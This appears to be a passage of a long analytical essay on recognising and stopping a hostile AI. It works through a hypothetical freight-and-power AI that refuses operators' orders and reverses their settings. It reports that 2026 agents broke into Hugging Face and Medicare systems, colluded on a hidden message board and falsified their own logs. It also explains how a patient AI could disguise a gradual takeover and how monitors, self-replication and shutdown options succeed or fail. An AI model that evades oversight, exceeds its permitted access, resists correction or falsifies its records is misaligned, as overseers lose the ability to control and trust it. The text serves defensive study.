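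If the railway company kept a copy of the freight-and-power AI from before Monday, its engineers could start with that. But the translation is partial, and Graves warns that any monitoring channel is reliable only to the extent that the subject can't perform for it. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a newer model's blackmail rate was "near zero", but that is less reassuring if its models can often tell when they are being tested.

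### Missed threats and false alarms

People could fail to recognize that the freight-and-power AI is hostile and perhaps lose control for good, or they could attack it when it is harmless. If they attack a harmless AI, they may never learn that it was harmless, because they will have destroyed most of the evidence.

How often an alarm is right depends heavily on how rare hostile AIs are. Graves expects that "most anomalies will have innocent explanations". The numbers below show how much rarity matters, but they are invented, like those in the wait-or-act model.

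Suppose a government tests 1,000 AI systems with trusted access, and 10 of them are hostile. The test catches 90% of hostile systems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 hostile systems and about 50 harmless ones, and the chance that a flagged system is hostile is

9/(9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%.

So more than five in six alarms are false, even though the test catches nine in ten hostile systems. In the wait-or-act model, a 15% chance of hostility is just enough to justify low-harm restraint, which needed 12%, but far too low for a destructive attack, which needed 57%.

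A second test would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. A system that failed both would then have about a 77% chance of being hostile. But a government that acted only after two failures would miss about two of the ten hostile systems instead of one. The errors may well be related, because a hostile AI that recognises tests could pass both and a harmless one with strange habits could fail both.

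The government could make its test more sensitive instead. If the test caught 99% of hostile systems but flagged 20% of harmless ones, investigators would have to clear about 20 harmless systems for each hostile one they found. They might become less careful after clearing the first hundred.

The freight-and-power AI has already refused orders, so suspicion starts higher. With the 20% starting chance used earlier, failing the original test would raise the chance of hostility to about 82%, and passing would lower it to about 3%. But a hostile superintelligence might pass the test most of the time. If only one hostile AI in ten failed, a pass would leave the chance at about 19%, and a failure would raise it only to 33%, because most AIs that failed would be harmless. With a test that weak, a government could defend restraint but not an attack, whatever the result.

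### Would a takeover look like a takeover?

These calculations assume that people have a clear event to react to. Thane Ruthenis argues in *Humanity vs AGI Will Never Look Like Humanity vs AGI* (2023) that a capable AI would never provide one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can match people at most intellectual work.) Such an AI would always have a respectable reason for acquiring more power, remain useful to somebody, and make sure that switching it off did obvious harm. People who called for drastic action would sound hysterical, so governments would respond with slow, measured steps.

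Ruthenis thinks the difference between 90% and 99% confidence matters a great deal when many people have to act together, and that a whole society would reach 99% only if the AI blundered badly. He dates a takeover to the point when the AI is too firmly established to remove. This could happen without anyone noticing.

If he is right, the freight-and-power AI either made a mistake on Monday or no longer needed to hide. A more careful AI would have accepted the operators' new settings and later found reasons to undo them, such as a storm one week and a faulty transformer the next. A port would rent it spare servers in case of an outage. Two dispatchers would retire, and their manager, having seen how rarely anyone needed them, would not replace them. Each of these events has an innocent explanation, which may often be true.

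One reader of the post objected that concealment takes time and effort, and asked why an AI with enough computing power and physical control would spend ten years on a quiet takeover if an open one was quicker. The objection is weaker if the AI has no reason to hurry.

Another reader argued that Ruthenis's problem also applies to friendly AIs, because they too would gather resources at first, and people might be unable to tell them from hostile ones. Someone replied that a friendly AI would hold back where seeking power caused conflict. This suggests testing an AI by asking it to give something up. A benign freight-and-power AI could return one power station without losing much, which would reassure people, but a hostile AI could do the same. People would learn more by asking for something a hostile AI could not safely lose, such as control over its own backup copies.

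A third reader expected AIs to gain influence openly and gradually, for "pretty banal motives", much as young people take over from old ones. Counter-intelligence would be almost useless against this, because there would be no secret to uncover. Everyone could know how much AIs controlled and still disagree about whether to mind.

A plot this large would be harder to hide. An AI that is taking over an economy needs chips, buildings and electricity, and somebody has to deliver them. Its copies have to communicate, and some of their messages will end up in records that people can read. Ruthenis's argument is strongest when people see only one event at a time. Investigators who compared the port's rental contract with the grid's power figures might notice a pattern that neither the port nor the grid operator could see alone. In 2026, OpenAI's agents left many traces, and people took weeks to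 connect them.

### How long people took to notice in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of warnings.

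| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After another alarm, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
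| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alarm about activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to identify its own agents, and about eight weeks from the first sighting in May. Some staff had seen the message board before the attack, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not grasped its importance. thezvi's account, in which the company learned of the board only after the attack, is too simple. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have made the same sort of mistake as Israel's analysts, since hacking looks fairly normal in a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company now accepts that some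 early signals could have led to a quicker response.

The discovery also involved some luck. The alarm on 19 July was about break-ins at OpenAI that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating the alarm, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and it also came across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that weekend, the two companies might have taken longer to share what they had found.

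After identifying the culprit, OpenAI did not immediately know where all of it was. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. They found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI was searching its own computers for models it had built, which were not known to be hiding.

Traces are useful only if investigators can trust them. According to METR, the agents extensively researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Axios reports that agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The records were so long that METR's investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. People investigating a superintelligence might likewise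 be unable to read the evidence without help from AI they could not trust.

The Australian case took longer. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions. When the Medicare statistics service blocked its access to some information, it found a way into non-public files. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that it did not reach individual patient records. OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August and emailed the government agency responsible on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled on 23 November, reports that staff read the email the next day and that the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

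Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, 55 passed before OpenAI logged what had happened. Waiting the other 29 was largely its choice. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it now thinks it should share partial information sooner. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Unlike Hugging Face, the Medicare service apparently did not notice its intruder without help.

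OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It is spending over $500,000 a day on using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of its records for more incidents. This supports the view that large operations leave traces, but it also shows that those traces can go unnoticed for a long time.

Better procedures could shorten these delays. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the hacking test, and it says the monitoring on its released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Companies can also agree to warn victims within a day. But the delays are still uncomfortably long compared with the 34-day example of Bess's rapid takeoff. An AI that began improving at that speed on the day of the Medicare breach would have finished three weeks before OpenAI logged the incident.

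These incidents show how quickly people notice an AI doing something forbidden, but they are little evidence of how quickly people would recognise that a superintelligence was hostile. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR believes that a full investigation of such an incident should examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

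We also can't use the incidents to estimate the share of hostile AIs that people would detect, which is an input to the wait-or-act model. These are only the cases that somebody found, and nobody knows how many others there were. And the agents were careless in ways a superintelligence might avoid. For example, in early July they used the service behind their message board so heavily that it crashed, which set off an alarm.

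In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one people get. OpenAI has promised better monitoring, but future AIs will probably learn from the published reports too, which explain how investigators traced the agents.

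## Could an AI that has spread worldwide be destroyed?

Suppose investigators connect the traces in time, and governments conclude that the freight-and-power AI is hostile. They may still be unable to destroy it.

### Why pulling the plug stops working

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called its *weights*, plus the software that runs it. It can act only while chips are processing those numbers, and chips need electricity. When the AI ran in one company's building, a technician could stop it in seconds by cutting the power. She could then wipe the disks without rushing, since a file that nobody is running can't copy itself.

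If people shut down the building where the AI was running, a second copy abroad would keep running. That copy would have the same weights, and therefore the same abilities and probably the same goals. People would have to stop every running copy and find every stored one. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start up again once people relaxed their emergency measures.

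The chance of destroying every copy of the AI falls quickly as the number of copies grows. Suppose engineers have a 99% chance of finding and erasing each copy, independent of the others. They would erase all of 10 copies about 90% of the time and all of 100 copies about 37% of the time. With 1,000 copies, their chance of erasing them all would be about 1 in 23,000.

People may not need to erase every copy. A copy on a disconnected disk does nothing until someone plugs it in, and a copy on an old laptop might run too slowly to be a threat, if it ran at all. An attack could therefore succeed even if a few stored copies survived, as long as they couldn't get onto computers powerful enough to run them well. But people would then have to monitor every large computer for years.

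### How well AI systems can copy themselves today

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the skills an AI would need to spread without help. Its *RepliBench* tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had success rates above 60% by summer 2025.

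These are simplified versions of single steps, and a real AI would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The models were also weaker at the later stages, which were installing a copy on new machines and keeping it running. AISI judged the models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions" and had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

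The tests behind that judgement date from 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has since reported AI models completing the whole cycle on test machines, with copies that made further copies. The researchers had made the machines easy to break into, and Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) points out that real networks often have stronger protection.

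Anthropic has studied whether small models could spread through household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes, which are often poorly secured. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* that small models could manage many of the steps but struggled to complete the full sequence. Larger models completed it in tests where Anthropic had removed some of the security. The company warned that small models might replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Nobody could stop such a network from one central point.

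A superintelligence would run poorly on a network of ovens. Anthropic ran one model across 15 cheap television devices, and it worked, but slowly, according to Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, a Romanian report on the costs an escaped AI would face. Anthropic expects such systems to spread slowly, but a larger AI could still use them as hiding places.

To survive, a copy of an AI also needs servers that stay available, and somebody normally has to pay for them. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of reporting by TechCrunch, says that engineers have so far contained the incidents of 2026 by switching the models off. In the same article, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside an AI company, which already has the servers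 and software to run powerful models. In July, OpenAI had trouble finding all of its own research models, which gives this worry some support.

Experts disagree about how much this evidence proves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. The rating measures the quality of the evidence, not the probability that an AI could replicate, and it covers models only up to mid-2025. The paper also notes that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. For example, a realistic test of whether a self-copying AI could survive on the internet would require releasing one.

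Sourbut (2026) notes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers, but that a full escape remains hypothetical. In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*).

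The freight-and-power AI's customers installed it in data centres in many countries and paid the bills, so it would not have had to hijack anything. An AI that people want can become very hard to remove even if it lacks the skills that AISI tests for, so slow progress on those tests would be only limited reassurance.

### Michael Vermeer's three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, November 2025, PE-A4361-1), from the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed public study of how to destroy a widespread AI. It covers a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI sent against the rogue one.

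He chose them because they could conceivably reach the whole world and because the United States might be able to use them alone and at short notice. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. He also leaves out missile strikes on power stations and computing sites, because after a brief look he thought they would be hard to carry out worldwide.

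Vermeer also assumes that the AI has spread worldwide or soon will, and that somebody has already established that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat. His attack is therefore pre-emptive in the sense used earlier. Governments would rarely have such clear evidence. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator in November 2026, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a technology contact suspected superintelligence, though Mullin was 98% certain that nobody had attacked the systems. According to IBTimes UK, investigators traced the problems to a software bug, a router installation and a shortage of network capacity. The episode shows that a frightened official might readily blame an AI for ordinary technical faults.

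### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which causes voltage surges in wires and can destroy connected electronics. The United States saw this effect in 1962, when it set off a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, according to 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*. A government could in principle use such pulses to destroy the computers an AI runs on. Vermeer thinks this would make sense only if four assumptions held.

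The pulse would have to damage the machines running the AI. Ordinary buildings weaken it, and a metal-clad building with no windows cuts the field inside to about a tenth. Large data centres may well have this protection. Vermeer thinks the effect on real equipment probably can't be known without setting off a pulse. The power grid is more vulnerable because long wires pick up more energy, so the pulse might cut off the AI's electricity even if its chips survived.

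The attacker would also need enough warheads. Each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, so covering all of it would take about 1,500. The explosions would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. An AI that survived the early explosions could move its work elsewhere during the gaps.

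Other nuclear powers would have to not retaliate. Detonating dozens of warheads above rival countries would cripple their infrastructure and, without credible warning, would look like the start of a nuclear war. Their governments might have minutes to decide whether to believe that the target was an AI.

Finally, people would need to know that the pulse would harm the AI's plans more than their own chances of survival, or in Vermeer's words, that "the cure was not worse than the disease". If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, people would have destroyed the communications and power they needed to fight it.

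Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, particularly if the attack had to cover the world. When people know which sites an AI is using, he thinks they would probably do better to cut power to a data centre or a region. So the pulse is most attractive when people don't know where the AI is, but then they also couldn't check whether the pulse had worked.

### Shutting down the internet

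An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from working together, but it would not erase any of them. People would still have to find and remove each copy, and organise the search without the internet.

The internet has few central points to attack. Thousands of separately owned networks pass traffic to one another and can reroute it when a network fails. The American government would need to control nearly all the largest network companies at once to disable this routing system, and most of them are probably based abroad. Vermeer also doubts that a capable AI would be cut off for long, since it might set up new routes through machines it controlled.

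The system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks easier to disable. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many networks keep local copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. After that, people would be unable to find websites. The names exist mainly for human convenience, and an AI that had stored the numerical addresses could carry on without them, so disabling the system could easily hurt people more than the AI.

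Physically disconnecting the cables would be harder for the AI to evade, but much harder to carry out. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. A few sites carry a large share of the traffic, so disabling them would slow the AI's communications and might isolate whole regions. Satellites and companies' private cables would still connect the rest. Vermeer thinks a complete physical disconnection would be impossible to achieve in time to be useful.

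Slowing the AI down could still be worthwhile. If its copies had to share power stations across a continent and could exchange very little data, they might make mistakes or work against each other. But hospitals, banks, traffic systems and armed forces all rely on the same connections. Without preparation, a long shutdown would do enormous economic damage and probably kill people, and freight companies would have to move food without being able to place orders.

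### Sending another AI after it

A specialised AI might do far less damage, because it could attack the rogue AI without damaging power stations. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would multiply across computers and use up the processing time the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

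Either program would have to break into computers, establish itself there and keep working while a very capable opponent tried to remove it. These abilities are much of what makes a rogue AI hard to stop. A hunter that had to ask people's permission before each move might be too slow to win, but one that could act freely might leave them with two AIs outside their control. Vermeer acknowledges that it may be impossible to build a hunter that is both strong enough to win and controllable.

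Digital vermin could be built with an off switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, since cleaning up the vermin afterwards might matter less than stopping the AI. That is reasonable if the alternative is extinction, but a bad choice if the alternative is an AI that keeps the trains running and refuses to give up power, because the vermin might go on crippling computers for years after the AI was gone.

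The hunter might have much more computing power, because governments could give it whole data centres, while a rogue AI that relies on stolen computing power has to gather it from scattered machines. This advantage is smaller in the Monday case, and might even be reversed, because the freight-and-power AI already runs in data centres and decides how much electricity each station sends out.

Vermeer still considers specialised AI more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, though nobody has built a hunter that could do this. Governments would have to build and test one before a superintelligence escaped, because afterwards they might not be able to tell whether they could trust the AI helping them write it.

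### Combining the options

Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the options by sending out the hunters first, then shutting down the internet to keep any surviving copies of the AI apart, and using the pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because an internet shutdown would also stop the hunters from spreading, and a pulse might destroy the data centres they ran on.

Vermeer draws three conclusions:

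- The technical tools that exist now are unlikely to defeat an AI that has spread around the world.
- Governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, because one country acting alone at short notice would run great risks and probably fail.
- Since a cure may not exist, preventing such an AI from arising is extremely important.

The case for planning is the best supported. All three options are weaker because they require one country to act suddenly and alone, and Vermeer expects that countries with a plan could act together locally and do less damage. His conclusion about existing tools covers only the options he examined. He left out power cuts at known sites, which are probably the most promising attack on an AI that still depends on large data centres. Gruetzemacher, who is also pessimistic about attacking a widespread AI at the last minute, was one of the paper's peer reviewers,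 so their agreement is not entirely independent.

### What the AI still needs from people

Vermeer's AI would also be harder to defeat than the one in the Monday case, because he supposes it could survive and function without human maintainers. The Monday AI still needs people for electricity, repairs and new chips.

The first thing to harm the AI would be a loss of electricity. When a data centre loses grid power, it switches to batteries and then to generators, which usually run out of fuel within days unless someone delivers more. Without technicians, the AI would decline over weeks or months as pumps, fans and disks failed.

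Withholding new chips would work much more slowly. If, for illustration, a tenth of the AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have half of them after six and a half years. If it also halved the computing power it needed for the same work each year, it would grow more capable while its hardware wore out. A chip embargo could limit how far the AI expanded, but would be a weak way to destroy the AI.

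However, the AI needs only some people. A few thousand technicians might keep its most important sites running because it paid them well, frightened them or had convinced them that it was good for the world. It could then stop depending on humanity as a whole long before robots replaced anyone. An attacker would have to cut off those technicians too, and some of them might defend the sites.

Robots would remove an AI's dependence on people in stages. A robot that can replace a failed disk makes the technician unnecessary, but people still have to manufacture the disk. Advanced chips would probably be among the last things an AI learned to make by itself, because making them requires specialised machines and very pure materials from suppliers in many countries. RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to prepare for the convergence of robotics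 and frontier AI.

The AI could become able to survive without people long before it could expand without them. Gruetzemacher thinks it would need five kinds of infrastructure to operate worldwide, but that some of these could be enough for it to survive in one region. For example, switching off the national grid would not stop an AI in a remote data centre with its own solar farm, a warehouse of spare parts and a few repair robots, even if it could not make new chips. To judge how long an attack would remain possible, governments should probably count sites like this rather than wait for the first chip factory without human staff.

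### Would an attack hurt people more than the AI?

Vermeer's worry about the pulse applies to any attack on something that people and the AI share. An attack that destroyed 90% of the AI's computers and 90% of everyone else's would do great damage but leave the balance between them roughly where it was. The outcome would then depend on who recovered faster. If the AI could double its remaining capacity every month, it would recover fully in a little over three months, while people would take about 20 months if each doubling took them six.

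Those figures apply to an AI with its own robots. An AI that needed human engineers could rebuild only as fast as they were willing to work, so people could withstand heavier losses. An attack that made sense in one year might therefore be suicidal ten years later, if the AI had its own robots by then.

People are also at a disadvantage because a stored copy of an AI needs no food, water or electricity. It can remain unchanged on a disk through a month without power, while people who depend on ventilators, refrigerated medicine or pumped water die. When engineers restore the grid, they also restore power to the AI. Gruetzemacher therefore wants people to contain a rogue AI first and remove it before they lift the emergency measures, since otherwise they would face the same threat again.

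The wait-or-act model gives a rough idea of how much certainty different attacks would require. R is again the value of the world after a successful attack, and s is the chance of beating a hostile AI. The numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.

| Attack | R | s | Chance of hostility needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pulse | 0.20 | 0.1 | 98% |
| Long internet shutdown, then a search for copies | 0.60 | 0.2 | 77% |
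| Power cuts at data centres known to run the AI | 0.85 | 0.4 | 31% |

The pulse is a poor choice even if people are certain that the AI is hostile, unless the AI threatens to kill nearly everyone. Suppose that life under the AI would be grim but survivable, and worth 0.3. Even a pulse that worked perfectly would leave people with 0.2, so surrendering would be better. Vermeer considers the pulse only against threats to humanity's existence or to the American government, and the threat to humanity's existence is a much stronger reason for using it.

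Cutting power at known sites works better because it harms the AI more than it harms people. A data centre stops working when it loses power, but the town next to it can keep its supply if engineers can separate the two. This advantage would disappear if a dangerous AI didn't need large sites and could run well on millions of household devices. Anthropic's experiment with television boxes ran slowly and doesn't show that this is possible, but it doesn't rule it out for later models.

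Preparation could make even a wide attack less harmful. Gruetzemacher recommends securing food and medicine supplies and adding backup power, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect their people to survive it. Hospitals with a month of fuel would raise R for every row in the table. But they would not raise s, and a government might overestimate its chance of winning because it could now withstand the damage from an attack.

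On Monday, the more selective attack would also be hard to carry out. To cut off a data centre and spare the town, engineers need to control the switches, but the freight-and-power AI reverses every setting they change. They would have to send people to the substations to open the breakers by hand, and the dispatchers who know which breakers to open may have retired.

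## Could an AI with worldwide reach be restrained instead?

Governments that can't erase every copy of the freight-and-power AI might try to limit what the copies can do. But some computer scientists argue that even containment is impossible, and offer a mathematical proof.

### A proof that containment is impossible

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and otherwise lets it run. Such a strategy needs a harm-checker, a program that always determines correctly whether running any given program on a given input will harm humans.

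To show that no perfect harm-checker can exist, they link it to the *halting problem*, an older puzzle about whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single method answers this correctly for every program. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the method on its own code and does the opposite of what the method predicts. The program would run for ever if the method predicted that it would stop, and stop if the method predicted that it would run for ever, so either prediction would be wrong.

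The proof about harm then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I and, once T has finished, does something that harms people.
4. The new program harms people if T stops. If T runs for ever, the harmful part never begins.
5. Give the new program to the harm-checker. If it answers "harmful", T stops, and if it answers "harmless", T runs for ever.
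6. The harm-checker can therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Turing proved that nothing can, so the harm-checker doesn't exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues must also assume that it can run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world, and that it can harm people. To judge the AI, a harm-checker would then have to judge every program the AI might run.

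### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers usually need to check only one. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have also proved that a particular operating system does what its designers intended. An AI's designers could also build it not to run arbitrary programs, which would make the extra assumption false.

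Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think this won't help with a superintelligence, because people would want it to tackle epidemics, poverty and climate change, which require a much more open-ended program. That is reasonable for a general problem-solver, but the freight-and-power AI spends much of its time scheduling trains. A railway could hand that job to a simpler, verified program, though freight might move a little more slowly.

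They also accept that an approximate harm-checker could have a very small error rate, though never zero. Even a small rate matters if the AI makes many decisions. A checker that was wrong once in a million decisions would make about one mistake a day if the AI made a million decisions a day.

Most restraint doesn't require anyone to predict what the AI will do. A technician who opens a circuit breaker stops the AI's good and bad plans alike. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only a control that blocks everything harmful and permits everything else. They acknowledge that people could isolate a superintelligence completely, for instance in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), but would lose its benefits. So they show that nobody can guarantee perfect safety while keeping all of the AI's usefulness, a weaker conclusion than their title suggests.

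CSER's reply is more useful to people designing an AI than to people already facing one. Nobody built the freight-and-power AI to be easy to verify, and CSER accepts that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice even if they are predictable in principle.

### Limits that bind any intelligence

Researchers at RAND use mathematics to argue for the opposite conclusion. Gruetzemacher credits Edward Geist and Alvin Moon (2025) with the insight that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if they can build their defences on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, apply this to security engineering. They look for limits of three kinds:

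- **Computation:** some calculations would take far too long on any computer.
- **Information:** nobody can extract a secret from data that doesn't contain it.
- **The physical world:** even a brilliant plan takes time, energy and equipment to carry out.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. If AIvan can find stored keys, Alice and Bob move theirs offline. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, they add Faraday shielding and then encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. In the extreme case, AIvan can invent new physics, and they fall back on a *one-time pad*.

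A one-time pad is a list of truly random letters as long as the message. Alice and Bob use it once and then destroy it. Alice shifts each letter of her message by the matching letter on the pad. Suppose AIvan intercepts the letters QXB. One pad would turn them into YES and another into OFF, and both pads are equally likely. Greater intelligence would not help AIvan, because the intercepted letters contain no information about which message Alice sent.

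Governments could encrypt orders to substation crews with one-time pads, but they would first have to deliver the pads by hand. The pads would also hide only the contents of the orders, so the freight-and-power AI might still notice forty vans setting off for forty substations at once.

### How secure is encryption?

Few people use one-time pads, because they are inconvenient. Most internet traffic relies on public-key encryption, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key even if somebody is listening. It works because some calculations seem much easier to do than to undo. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but no one knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the result.

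Nobody has proved that there is no fast way to break modern encryption. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) warns that AI might find one. A large enough quantum computer could break much of today's public-key encryption, though nobody has built one, and several of the proposed replacements have shown weaknesses. Researchers broke one, SIKE, in 2022 with about an hour of computing on an ordinary PC. In August 2026, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on McEliece, a scheme that had survived for nearly 50 years. Their preliminary estimates put its security below the American standards agency's threshold. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has found new attacks on two encryption methods, including a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher.

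Symmetric encryption, in which both sides already share a key, looks much safer. Trying every 256-bit key at a billion billion keys a second would take more than 10⁵¹ years. A mathematical shortcut might still exist, but there are many different ways to scramble a message thoroughly, and it would be surprising if one trick broke them all. The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly worries less, in *Quantum Computing and Cryptography*, about symmetric ciphers than about public-key methods based on number theory, which "feel more fragile".

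Restraint depends heavily on which cryptographic methods survive. According to AI Frontiers, digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, could still work without public-key encryption. People could then still send a robot an order that the AI couldn't forge. But replacing a broken algorithm usually takes 10 to 20 years, and a superintelligence that broke one might keep it secret. Willison (2026) quotes a more hopeful view of the timing, that this is a good moment for AI to expose weak algorithms because the world is already moving to new ones.

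An AI may not need to break encryption, because even perfect encryption doesn't protect a power station if the program that checks the password has a bug. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, writes that AI has a "superhuman ability to find vulnerabilities in software" and will probably become similarly good at fixing them. He doesn't know whether attackers or defenders will gain the advantage.

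*10 quick takes about AGI* gives a more general reason for caution about mathematical limits. Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, mostly concerns methods that solve every case of a problem exactly, so it is of little use for predicting what an AI can do in practice. A problem may be too hard to solve in general while the one case the AI needs to solve is easy. CSER's objection to the impossibility proof is similar, except that here the point helps the AI.

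### Chaotic systems

Chaos limits prediction because, in a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially into a large error in predicting the future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses weather as its main example. Forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than guessing from local historical averages.

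Better instruments help surprisingly little. If an error doubles every τ days, a forecast remains useful for about

T = τ log₂(E/e₀) days,

where e₀ is the error at the start and E is the largest error that anyone can tolerate. Suppose errors double once a day. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would then extend the forecast by only ten days, and measurements a million times more accurate by twenty. No intelligence can remove the error entirely, because quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms.

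A superintelligence planning a takeover over several years would therefore lack reliable forecasts of many things that affect it, perhaps including how particular people will react. But it might not need them. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* at LessWrong notes that people cope with unpredictable weather by preparing for whatever comes. Although the freight-and-power AI can't know how windy it will be next month, it can keep spare gas turbines ready.

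Another reader argued that chaos can even help a powerful agent, because a small push at the right moment can greatly change a chaotic system's course. Someone replied that the agent would have to keep pushing, since the system drifts off course once the agent loses contact with it. If that is right, people could weaken an AI's control over events by cutting its access, even if they couldn't find its copies.

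### People are still a weak point

An AI that can't break out of confinement can try to persuade someone to release it. About twenty years ago, Yudkowsky ran experiments in which he played an AI confined to a box and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. He succeeded often, but not always. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to control precisely or for long. A LessWrong reader replied that ordinary people manipulate one another all the time without being able to predict each other exactly.

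Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels" because an attacker who persuades a guard bypasses the security system. They think persuasion is risky for an AI, since the attempt may fail and the person may report it. To make persuasion riskier, organisations can require several people to approve a dangerous action, or split a password so that nobody knows all of it.

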